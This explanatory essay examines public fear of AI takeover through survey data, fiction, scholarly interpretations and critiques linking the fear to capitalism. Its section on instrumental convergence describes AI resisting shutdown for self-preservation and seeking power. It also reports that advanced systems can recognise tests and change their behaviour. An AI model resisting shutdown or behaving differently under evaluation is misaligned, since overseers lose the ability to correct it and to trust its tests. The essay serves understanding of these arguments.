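When asked directly in surveys, people do say that feelings would make AI more dangerous. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 percent disagreed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) similarly found more concern about sentient AI than about AI in general. These results are stronger than the experimental ones, perhaps because asking people to compare the two kinds of machine suggests that the difference matters. Respondents may also have assumed that a machine with feelings would have a will of its own.

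If fear of AI depended on seeing a mind in the machine, many people who aren't afraid should say that AI has no mind. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons Americans gave for rejecting it. Only 5 percent said that AI couldn't do harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous.

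### How a machine could be dangerous without malice

Researchers who fear an AI takeover mostly worry about an indifferent system rather than a malicious one. A malicious system would harm people because it wanted them to suffer or submit, while an indifferent one would harm them as a side effect of pursuing something else, as builders destroy an anthill when they flood a valley for a dam. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once wrote that the more probable danger was an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

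*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, but not out of hatred. It pursues its own objectives, acquiring resources and protecting itself along the way, and ends up competing with people or displacing them.

These chains rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes final goals, which an agent ultimately wants, from instrumental goals, which are useful only as steps towards them. For example, a woman who wants to open a restaurant and a man who wants to sail round the world have different final goals, but both have reason to save money.

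Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged for the same kind of reason, since an unplugged robot wins no games. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even without a survival instinct. This answers LeCun and Zador, who thought that a machine without the instinct wouldn't try to preserve itself.

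The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to power in general. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) summarises it, an AI that dominated humanity could pursue its other goals without human interference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that companies can't reliably choose what an AI will want, because they train it instead of writing its goals line by line.

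*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasises that whether a capable AI will seek power depends on the system, its objective and the limits it operates under.

### A toy calculation, and an objection to it

An example shows why staying on is useful for so many goals. Suppose an AI system can either accept shutdown or stay on and run a library, a farm or a railway. Each of these four endings has a reward, a number for how well it satisfies the system's goal. Nobody knows the goal, so we draw each reward independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The system picks the ending with the highest reward.

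All four rewards come from the same distribution, so each ending is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is best one time in four, and staying on, which leads to the other three endings, is best three times in four. If staying on led to 99 possible endings instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100. The rewards include nothing for survival or power, and staying on is usually best because it leaves more endings available.

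The figure depends on how the endings are counted. If shutdown also came in three versions that made a difference to the system's goal, such as its work being saved, deleted or handed to a colleague, staying on would be best only half the time.

A more serious objection is that trained systems don't have random goals. Companies train AI to follow instructions, and they can reward it for accepting shutdown. The toy case can include this as a bonus, *b*, added to the reward for shutdown, so that staying on is best only if one of its three rewards exceeds shutdown's reward plus *b*. The chance that all three fall below a number *x* is *x*³. Averaged over the possible rewards for shutdown, the probability that staying on is best is 3/4 − *b* + *b*⁴/4. This probability falls from 75 percent with no bonus to about 27 percent with a bonus of 0.5 and about 1 percent with a bonus of 0.9. If training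 reliably produces a large bonus, the argument from random goals is much weaker.

Defenders of the argument can reply that deliberately chosen goals may give an AI more reason to avoid being shut down than random ones would. Customers want AI that fetches coffee, wins at chess or finishes reports, and a system can do these things only while it is running.

They can also point out that the bonus has to be part of what the system learned, which may differ from what its trainers rewarded, as it did with the coin-collecting agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners without calories. Tests may not reveal the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour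 accordingly.

These replies show that training might fail to produce a system that accepts shutdown, but not how often it will fail. Toy cases cannot settle that, because it depends on what training does to real systems. Experts are divided. Of the 111 surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 37 percent thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. But 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so many must have formed their views without this argument.

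Critics, including commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, have also accused Pinker of ignoring the possibility of an indifferent machine. That is partly unfair, because the Popular Science article does discuss such machines, including one that turns the universe into paper clips because someone told it to make them. Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

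Pinker's point about testing is partly persuasive, but it is weaker if a system can recognise a test. His point about stupidity conflicts with his own argument that being smart is different from wanting something. If they are different, an AI could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else, just as a tobacco executive can understand that customers want to stay healthy and still sell them cigarettes.

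### Malice, indifference or malfunction

The expert argument would justify fear of an indifferent machine, but it doesn't show that the public fears one. People might instead picture a machine that hates them, or a malfunction, such as a missile-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack.

Pollsters don't seem to have asked people to choose among these three. Quinnipiac's question about autonomous AI agents harming humanity would cover all of them, as would the item about AI going rogue in Anthropic's list of harms.

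Indirect evidence gives little support to the idea that people fear AI because they imagine it as malicious. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) asked US adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought about AI. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, found that two-thirds didn't trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it, and that it isn't under enough control and regulation. Inaccurate information is a kind of malfunction, and the bad actors are human. Too little control could lead to malfunction, human misuse or a malicious AI.

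These questions were about AI in general, though, and people may imagine something quite different when a pollster mentions human survival. Their wording may not reveal what they imagine. Someone who says that AI will "turn on us" may be picturing a vengeful robot or may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start. Mentioning a film is no clearer, since the computer in *2001* attacks its crew to protect itself, which makes it more like Omohundro's robot than a hateful one.

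A pollster could ask people who fear for human survival to describe how the disaster would happen. The pollster could then ask whether the AI would mean to hurt people, would be pursuing some other goal, or would have made a mistake.

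## Fiction and older stories of revolt and apocalypse

People who try to imagine how AI could destroy humanity can draw on about two centuries of stories. One common explanation of the fear is that people interpret real AI through these earlier stories. Some scholars add that the stories express even older fears, of rebellious slaves, foreign conquerors or the end of the world.

### From Frankenstein to The Matrix

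In early stories about artificial people, the danger was often deception. An essay on the history website Brewminate gives the example of E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), in which a young man falls in love with a woman called Olimpia and kills himself after discovering that she is an automaton. Audiences of the time had reason to think about trickery, because the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "machine" first shown in 1770, had a man hidden inside it.

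In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein worries about a takeover that never happens. He agrees to build his creature a mate, then tears her apart before she is finished because their children might become "a race of devils" and threaten the human species.

In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a newspaper, the future novelist Samuel Butler described a takeover that needed no violence. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines and concluded that they were improving much faster than animals. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would probably treat them well. People were already spending their lives tending machines, so nobody would notice a moment of defeat. Butler's remedy, perhaps not entirely serious, was an immediate "war to the death" against every machine. The letter is an early description of what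 Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a factory makes cheap workers out of artificial living matter and sells them worldwide. Human workers riot and smash the robots, so their opponents arm the robots against them, and governments later use the robots as soldiers. Eventually the robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The play already contains most of the elements of a modern takeover story, including people handing over their work and weapons long before the machines attack.

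Newspapers soon applied the idea to real machines. According to an account published by Oxford University Press (2018), the press of Alan Turing's day wrote that computers might leave humans as "degenerate serfs", or extinct as "victims of their own brain products". When the public could see a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, the press called it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". These reports appeared well before the famous films, so the films can't have started the fear, although *R.U.R.* or magazine stories might have.

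Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers, and he used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the expectation that they would. His robots obey three laws. A robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. Asimov thought engineers would build safety into robots as they do into other tools, but many of his plots depend on the laws producing results that nobody wanted. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly take control of it because they have concluded that this is the best way to keep humanity from harm. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, called the laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and found it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report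 had referred to them.

The computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has a more specific motive than most of its predecessors. As the economist Maximilian Kasy retells it in Literary Hub, crew members try to switch HAL off after an apparent error, and it kills them in the name of protecting the ship's secret mission. In *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts the computer network Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet decides that all people are a threat, including those it was built to defend, and starts a nuclear war. *The Matrix* (1999) begins long after the machines have won. They keep people in pods as a source of energy, connected to a simulation of ordinary life, and most of the prisoners don't know that a takeover happened.

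### Hopes that turn into fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) looked for patterns in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI. They found four hopes, each paired with a fear, and argued that control connects the two. People hope for much longer lives but fear becoming less than human. They hope for freedom from work but fear that nobody will need them. They hope AI will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then lose interest in one another. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear that it will turn on them.

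Skynet fits the last pair, since the military built it to defeat an enemy. *R.U.R.* combines two pairs. The factory's director promises an end to drudgery, but the robots make humans redundant and then massacre them.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) tested whether the public recognised these ideas in *Scary Robots*, a survey of 1,078 members of an online market research panel in the UK, with answers weighted to match the population. Those who had heard of AI, about 85 percent, read a one-sentence version of each hope and fear. They rated each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true on a similar scale. The table counts only scores at the ends of each scale, so it leaves out people who gave middling answers.

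| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: computers make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Fear: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Hope: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
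| Fear: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Hope: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Fear: enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Thirty percent of respondents thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than humans, while 16 percent thought it unlikely. However, the sentence they read didn't mention revolt or harm, so it was much milder than the plot of *The Terminator*. More people were worried than excited by smarter weapons and by the perfect friend, even though the researchers had classed both as hopes. This fits Cave and Dihal's idea that each hope already contains a corresponding fear.

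### Slaves, conquerors and the Last Judgment

The pairs describe what happens in the stories. Scholars have also tried to say what older fears the stories express, and they disagree.

Many readers see the robot as a slave or a worker who rises up against a master. *R.U.R.* supports this reading most directly, because its robots are property and address their manifesto to the "Robots of the world", echoing Marx and Engels. Frankenstein's creature tells Victor, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" In an 1824 debate on slavery in the British colonies, the foreign secretary George Canning argued against sudden emancipation by comparing a freed slave to Shelley's creature, with a man's strength and an infant's reason. If this reading is right, the fear of robots began with owners who suspected that the people whose labour they lived off had good reason to hate them.

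Later stories fit the reading less well. HAL doesn't rebel over its working conditions, and Skynet is hardly a servant, since it starts out in command of an arsenal. It also seems odd that people would have an owner's fear when they own nothing of the kind. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator*, expects robots to take his job, which makes him more like the rioting workers in *R.U.R.* than the factory's directors.

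The philosopher Stephen Cave, who co-developed the scheme of hopes and fears, has suggested a different origin. In a 2017 essay on the history of intelligence, he described how Western thinkers since Plato had used supposed differences in intelligence to decide who should rule, and how Europeans later used them to justify colonizing other peoples. In his account, people who grow up believing that cleverer people are entitled to rule will naturally expect a cleverer machine to rule them, as Europeans ruled the peoples they colonized.

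H. G. Wells made this comparison openly in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), although his invaders are Martians. Before readers condemn the Martians, Wells asks them to remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians. Butler was living in a settler colony when he wrote his letter about machines. The anthropologist Beth Singler, quoted by the University of Cambridge, observes that most AI narratives are written for and by young white men, whose forebears were more often the conquerors than the conquered. People still commonly assume that intelligence brings power. Kasy quotes Elon Musk, who called AI a threat at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and stressed that it would be "far more intelligent than us".

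But colonial history can also justify the fear. Europeans weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they often had better weapons and ships, and the results for those people were terrible. Someone who worries about a more capable AI may be generalizing from that record without feeling guilty about it. Cave's account also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that suspicion of AI is almost uncorrelated with seeing it as intelligent.

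Other scholars find the Last Judgment in these stories. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci examined popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, the present world is inadequate, a sudden transformation is coming, and people will get new bodies in a better world, in this case by copying their minds into machines. Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and among groups interested in superintelligence, and encountered despair about the coming end as well as hope. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls technology executives "prophets" and thinks early theories of superintelligence "read like medieval theology".

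Filmmakers have borrowed from the same tradition. The second *Terminator* film is subtitled *Judgment Day*. In *The Matrix*, the last human city is called Zion. An oracle has foretold the hero's coming, and he dies and returns to life.

But a prediction can resemble a religious apocalypse and still be reasonable. People called nuclear war Armageddon, for example, and the weapons that could cause it were real. The writers Geraci studied also mostly looked forward to the transformation, so the religious pattern explains enthusiasm for AI at least as well as fear of it.

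If religious ideas feed the fear, religious people might be expected to feel it more, and there is slight evidence that they do. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports that less religious Americans had more positive views of AI in national surveys from 2018 and 2019. That difference may have changed since then. Democrats were also more positive than Republicans in those surveys, but by September 2026 they were more likely to say that AI was developing too fast. Even if the religious difference remains, it may be explained by age, education or other differences between religious and non-religious Americans.

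### Whether fiction makes people afraid

Interpreting a story can't show how it affects an audience. Researchers have looked for media effects, which are changes in belief or feeling caused by films, books or news, but their results are weaker than the popularity of fiction as an explanation would suggest.

Liang and Lee (2017) used a May 2015 survey in which 1,541 US adults from a probability-based panel rated how afraid they were of various things. Four were about robots and AI, including "robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". On a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), the four averaged 1.93. People who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid (a correlation of 0.06). After Liang and Lee controlled for age, sex, education, income and employment, science fiction viewing explained about 0.4 percent of the variation in fear.

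A correlation of 0.06 is small. If fear and viewing both follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 people in the heavier-viewing half of the population would be in the more fearful half, compared with 48 of every 100 in the lighter-viewing half. Fear of robots and AI correlated much more strongly with fear of unemployment (0.23) and even with fear of loneliness (0.25).

The question about viewing could have hidden a stronger relationship because it covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction. Someone who watched many vampire dramas but had never seen a film about AI would have counted as a heavy viewer.

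Other surveys have had the opposite result. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, questioned 379 older adults, whose average age was 66, and found that those who recalled more films with robots were less anxious about robots. Participants who recalled sympathetic or humanlike robots were also less anxious. According to Penn State, the study asked for up to three films, and 160 people remembered one, 129 remembered two and 90 remembered three. These add up to 379, so everyone remembered at least one, and the study can't show how they would compare with people who remembered none. Remembering three films may also be a sign of a good memory or an interest in technology.

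A 2020 University of Delaware survey of about 1,900 US adults found that 67 percent of those who frequently watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 percent of those who didn't watch any. This doesn't strictly contradict Liang and Lee, because someone can be fascinated by robots, want more research on them and still be frightened by the idea of an independent one.

These correlations can mislead because people choose what they watch. Someone who already worries about AI may seek out films about it, which would produce a correlation even if the films didn't cause the fear. Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose AI films make everyone who watches them 0.3 points more afraid on Liang and Lee's scale, but mostly attract technology enthusiasts, who start out 0.3 points less afraid than other people. A survey would find no difference between viewers and non-viewers,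 although every viewer had become more afraid.

Tracking the same people over time helps somewhat, because researchers can see whether viewing comes before a change of opinion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with a national panel of Americans. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI, but watching science fiction did so only in combination with people's news habits and conversations about technology.

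Experiments address selection directly by randomly assigning what people see. *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) reports a field experiment in which 75 people met a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Beforehand, some read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. According to a summary by OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, those who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did. The story seems to have helped them make sense of a strange object.

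In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a full-length film, either *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, or a comparable one without robots. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such robots might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. Their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher, which could easily be chance. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect of half a point in either direction.

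Both experiments used stories about robots that people might meet in daily life, and the film's robot is a friend. Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology could have the opposite effect. Finding a robot eerie or being reluctant to use one is also quite different from fearing a takeover. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that science fiction in general calms people down, though they do make it hard to maintain that it always frightens them.

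Bingaman and colleagues did show people menacing machines. In March 2020 they randomly assigned 1,936 US adults to groups. Some saw pictures of a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw home robots, virtual assistants such as Siri, or no picture. Participants also read a claim that AI might improve lives, a claim that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. The researchers then asked for their views on developing, funding and banning AI, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

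The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants and read about progress. The interaction between pictures and text explained only about 1 percent of the variation in support. Perhaps people treat a frightening picture as relevant to real AI only when an argument accompanies it.

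In Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Half the respondents said which science fiction films they had seen and then gave their opinion of the weapons, while the other half answered in the reverse order. Thinking about the films first made no difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about the films. Carpenter argued elsewhere that people fear the weapons because the weapons themselves are scary, whatever campaigners call them.

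However, both of these experiments tested the effect of reminders. Most American adults have known about the Terminator for years, so they learn nothing new from a picture of it, and any lasting effect would already be present in the groups that saw no picture. People who have never watched the film know about it too. A student interviewed in Budapest said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Comparing people who watch such films with people who avoid them could therefore miss the story's effect. If it reaches almost everyone through jokes, memes and news photographs, both groups could be equally afraid because of it. Comparing countries with different traditions of robot stories, such as Japan and the United States, might avoid this problem, but the countries differ in many other ways.

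HAL and Skynet had been famous for decades by the time Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023, so old films alone can't explain the rise. But they could have prepared people to see danger in a chatbot that talked fluently.

### A picture for the fear, and an excuse to dismiss it

Fiction can also give people something to picture when they think about a danger, even if it doesn't create their fear. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had come into wide use. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

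The students imagined vivid bad futures, many of them straight from films. One simply said, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague or modest, such as better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, but most of them didn't expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was entirely unrealistic, while the rest generally saw some truth in it, greatly exaggerated. When they thought an extreme scenario was possible, they usually put it 100 or 200 years away.

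So a student could describe the end of the world in detail without being especially afraid of it. The interviews can't measure how common this is, because the sample was small, young and educated, and other researchers have found less fear of AI among educated people. Still, a ready-made picture would help explain why so few people bring up takeover themselves and so many say it concerns them once a pollster mentions it, since they don't have to work out what the pollster means.

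Cave and colleagues got far fewer references to fiction. When they asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 replies mentioned robots, but only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, six of them naming the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two *The Terminator*. The tasks were very different, though, since people have less need to draw on a film when defining AI in a sentence than when they have to come up with the plot of a catastrophe for an interviewer.

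Images from fiction can also make people fear the wrong thing. Cave and colleagues worried that thinking of AI as robots would make the public watch for machines with guns and overlook biased algorithms. It could also make people overlook the takeovers researchers describe, in which the AI might have no body and might act mostly by sending messages and moving money. Direct experience of AI seems to weaken the films' influence. In the later interviews, students relied more on what they had seen chatbots do, and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought that using AI had shown how exaggerated the films were, while others found the films more believable because a machine could already talk so well.

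The films can also make the danger easier to dismiss. A few of the students found them so relentlessly gloomy that they became more optimistic about AI in reaction. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may reject real concerns because the concerns sound like film plots.

Newspaper commentators sometimes do this openly. City A.M.'s *Malevolent superintelligence?* rejects Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that uses up the world's resources making paperclips. The article calls it "very early science fiction" taken from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Goethe's 1797 poem in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. It also attributes to Bostrom the view that intelligent machines will be hostile, although the paperclip machine is not. The comparison with Goethe is a good one, since the broom nearly drowns the apprentice by doing exactly what he told it to do, but it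 isn't evidence about whether engineers could stop a real system.

Many things have appeared in fiction before they happened. In an 1865 novel by Jules Verne, three men leave Florida for the Moon in a shell fired from an enormous gun. The gun would have killed them, but in 1968 three astronauts left Florida by rocket and flew around the Moon.

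## Fear of companies and of capitalism

Some science fiction writers think people fear AI less because of stories like theirs than because of the companies that build it. The best known of these writers is Ted Chiang, who wrote the story that the film *Arrival* is based on. In 2017 he offered an explanation of why technology executives feared superintelligence, and in 2021 he made a broader claim about why everyone else fears AI.

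### Ted Chiang's two arguments

In 2017 Elon Musk illustrated the danger of AI with a machine that picks strawberries. As it redesigned itself to pick more of them, it might destroy civilization and cover the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, asked why so many technologists took this seriously when most people found it absurd. His answer was that they already knew something that behaved like the strawberry machine, namely their own companies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

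1. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take almost any form, such as a kindly genie or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems.
2. Executives nevertheless imagine a machine that pursues one goal, grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and accepts no outside control.
3. Technology start-ups behave like this, or would like to.
4. The executives have therefore modelled the machine on their companies, and their fear of it is no evidence of a real threat.

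Chiang thought the fear was sincere. He reasoned that if the warnings were meant to distract the public from what companies were doing, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang wrote that Silicon Valley had unknowingly created "a devil in their own image."

He also argued that companies, like imaginary AIs such as the strawberry machine, don't show "insight", the ability to stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Anyone at Uber could have questioned this, but Chiang thinks markets discourage executives from doing so. He found it ironic that people wanted to align AI with human goals when nobody had managed to align Facebook or Amazon with them.

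The later argument is about the public. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted at length in the kottke.org blog post *Ted Chiang*, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". It has different premises:

1. People who fear a new technology mostly expect it to put them out of work or make their lives harder.
2. The technology doesn't do this by itself. Companies use it to lay people off because they want to cut costs and increase profits.
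3. People would fear the same technology much less under economic arrangements that protected them.
4. Most fear of technology, including AI, is therefore fear of how capitalism will use it.

According to the 2017 argument, running a ruthless company leads an executive to fear a ruthless machine. According to the 2021 argument, people who say they fear AI are actually afraid of what employers will do with it. The first is about what causes the fear and the second is about what people fear, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

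### The Denmark test

Chiang supported the third premise of the later argument with a thought experiment. He asked how much people would fear AI if the world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and child care, and perhaps free college and a basic income. He thought they would fear it much less.

The test supports Chiang on unemployment but supports him much less on human extinction. If a self-driving truck replaced Ron Theusch in this Danish world, he might miss the work, but he would still have health care and enough money to live on. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would find a basic income much less reassuring.

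Even the fear of unemployment may not be a fear of capitalism. Danish companies also compete for profit and lay off workers, but the workers have more protection afterwards. If people were much less afraid in a world like Denmark, that would show they fear losing their income without a safety net, which is a narrower complaint than Chiang's.

Surveys give mixed support to the claim that "most" fears are about companies or capitalism. Most Americans who saw job loss on Anthropic's list of harms were worried about it, but few of those who answered Pew in their own words mentioned it. More of them wrote about weaker human abilities or false information. Some may blame companies for those problems too, but a free chatbot from a public university could also leave students unable to write an essay.

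Researchers could run a version of the test by randomly assigning people to read about the same AI system being introduced in a country with strong worker protections or in one with none, then asking separately about jobs and human survival. The banking chatbot experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a little like this. Participants saw a greater threat to society when the chatbot served the bank instead of its users, but they still saw some threat when it served the users.

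### Whether executives are projecting

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang's first argument in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and a superintelligence might be alike in that both could pursue a goal while ignoring other things people value. For example, everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge.

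Alexander did not accept that this resemblance shows the fear is mistaken. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't show that fusion power is impossible. He was also wary of diagnosing projection, in which people attribute their own traits to someone else without realizing it. He described cases in which a woman says that her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, then learns that the husband has been abusing them.

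Chiang's argument also depends on where the worry started. Alexander pointed out that Nick Bostrom was at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky was, he thought, in Chicago when they developed the modern argument, and that technology executives took it up later. Turing, Good and Wiener had raised the possibility decades before Facebook existed. Silicon Valley's habits can't explain why any of these thinkers worried, but they could explain why some executives found the argument so convincing.

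Chiang's first premise has its own problems. One of Alexander's readers remarked that if a superintelligence could take almost any form, that is hardly a reason to expect a safe one. Even the harmless mathematician might seek resources, such as more computers, to prove more theorems. Other readers thought that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI to illustrate the dangers of capitalism. That fairly describes much of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that the executives' fears need not reflect a real threat, and the feared AI's resemblance to capitalism can't establish that claim.

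### Workers, managers and owners

In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) respond to Chiang's remark about capitalism by asking whom capitalism will use the technology against. They contrast union members with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has funded AI companies and warns that AI is an existential risk. Schmidt is more likely to use the technology on others than to have it used on him, so his fears about AI are probably different from a dockworker's. Blix and Glimmer think marketing explains some of the frightening talk about AI, but not why that talk appeals to people with nothing to sell.

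Workers' fear of AI begins with specific threats. American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, and dockworkers struck over automation the following year. Blix and Glimmer also argue that AI takes the results of earlier human work and makes them properties of a machine that even its makers don't fully understand. This is close to what Karl Marx called alienation, in which people's own labour becomes a power that someone else holds over them. If a company replaced a translator with a program trained on her past work, she would probably recognize her situation, though exaggerated, in a story about machines that rule over people.

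Owners have a different reason to be afraid. They depend on workers who can strike or rebel, and a robot that turns on its makers resembles a rebelling worker, as in *R.U.R.* *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (Villarreal, 2025), a review in the left-wing magazine Cosmonaut, says the book raises this possibility only in a brief aside. Its main explanation concerns the professionals and managers between owners and workers, who believe their intelligence earned them their position and fear that automation will push them down.

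Blix and Glimmer use an Amazon warehouse as an example. Amazon has automated much of the job of watching workers put goods on shelves, but it has had more trouble automating the shelving, which is lower in the hierarchy but requires constant judgment about objects and space. Blix and Glimmer say that the surveillance system, unlike the shelving robot, reminds people of Skynet because it involves power over others. In their view, people near the top find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom as frightening as death.

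Villarreal doubts the book's claim that people find surveillance software scarier than robots. He points to YouTube comments on videos by the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and suggests that people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose, so a more dexterous robot causes more anxiety. YouTube comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but the book's claim also needs better evidence.

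Villarreal's other objections are more serious. He says the book largely ignores the detailed arguments that many people who warn about AI have made. He recalls that early believers included isolated teenagers who liked science, met on online forums such as LessWrong, and had no managerial jobs to lose. He also thinks the book exaggerates how much AI takes from workers. The text companies train AI on usually remains available to everyone else, and a chatbot helped him write a useful program within days in a language he barely knew.

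Class could still influence which disasters people imagine. If Blix and Glimmer are right, a warehouse worker and a manager who both say that AI threatens humanity should describe different threats when an interviewer asks for details. But a manager's fear of losing status can't account for most public concern, because the 73 percent of adults who worry about human survival include many who have never managed anyone.

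### Corporations as slow AIs

Chiang compared companies to machines partly to criticize companies. The novelist Charles Stross (2017) took the comparison more literally in a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, where he called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They also replace their employees, including chief executives, the way a body replaces its cells.

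Stross thinks instrumental convergence applies to companies. A brewery and an insurance company have different goals, but both must bring in revenue or go out of business, so both have reason to lobby for laws that increase their revenue. He describes car makers, oil companies and road builders as parts of one system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in traffic accidents as a side effect of selling cars.

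His example also shows that people have some control over the system. Cars of the 1950s didn't come with seat belts as standard, and regulation has made later models far safer. Stross worries that regulation often fails, either because an industry's own people end up running the agency that regulates it or because the rules come too late. For instance, the European Union's rule on cookie warnings took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways of tracking visitors.

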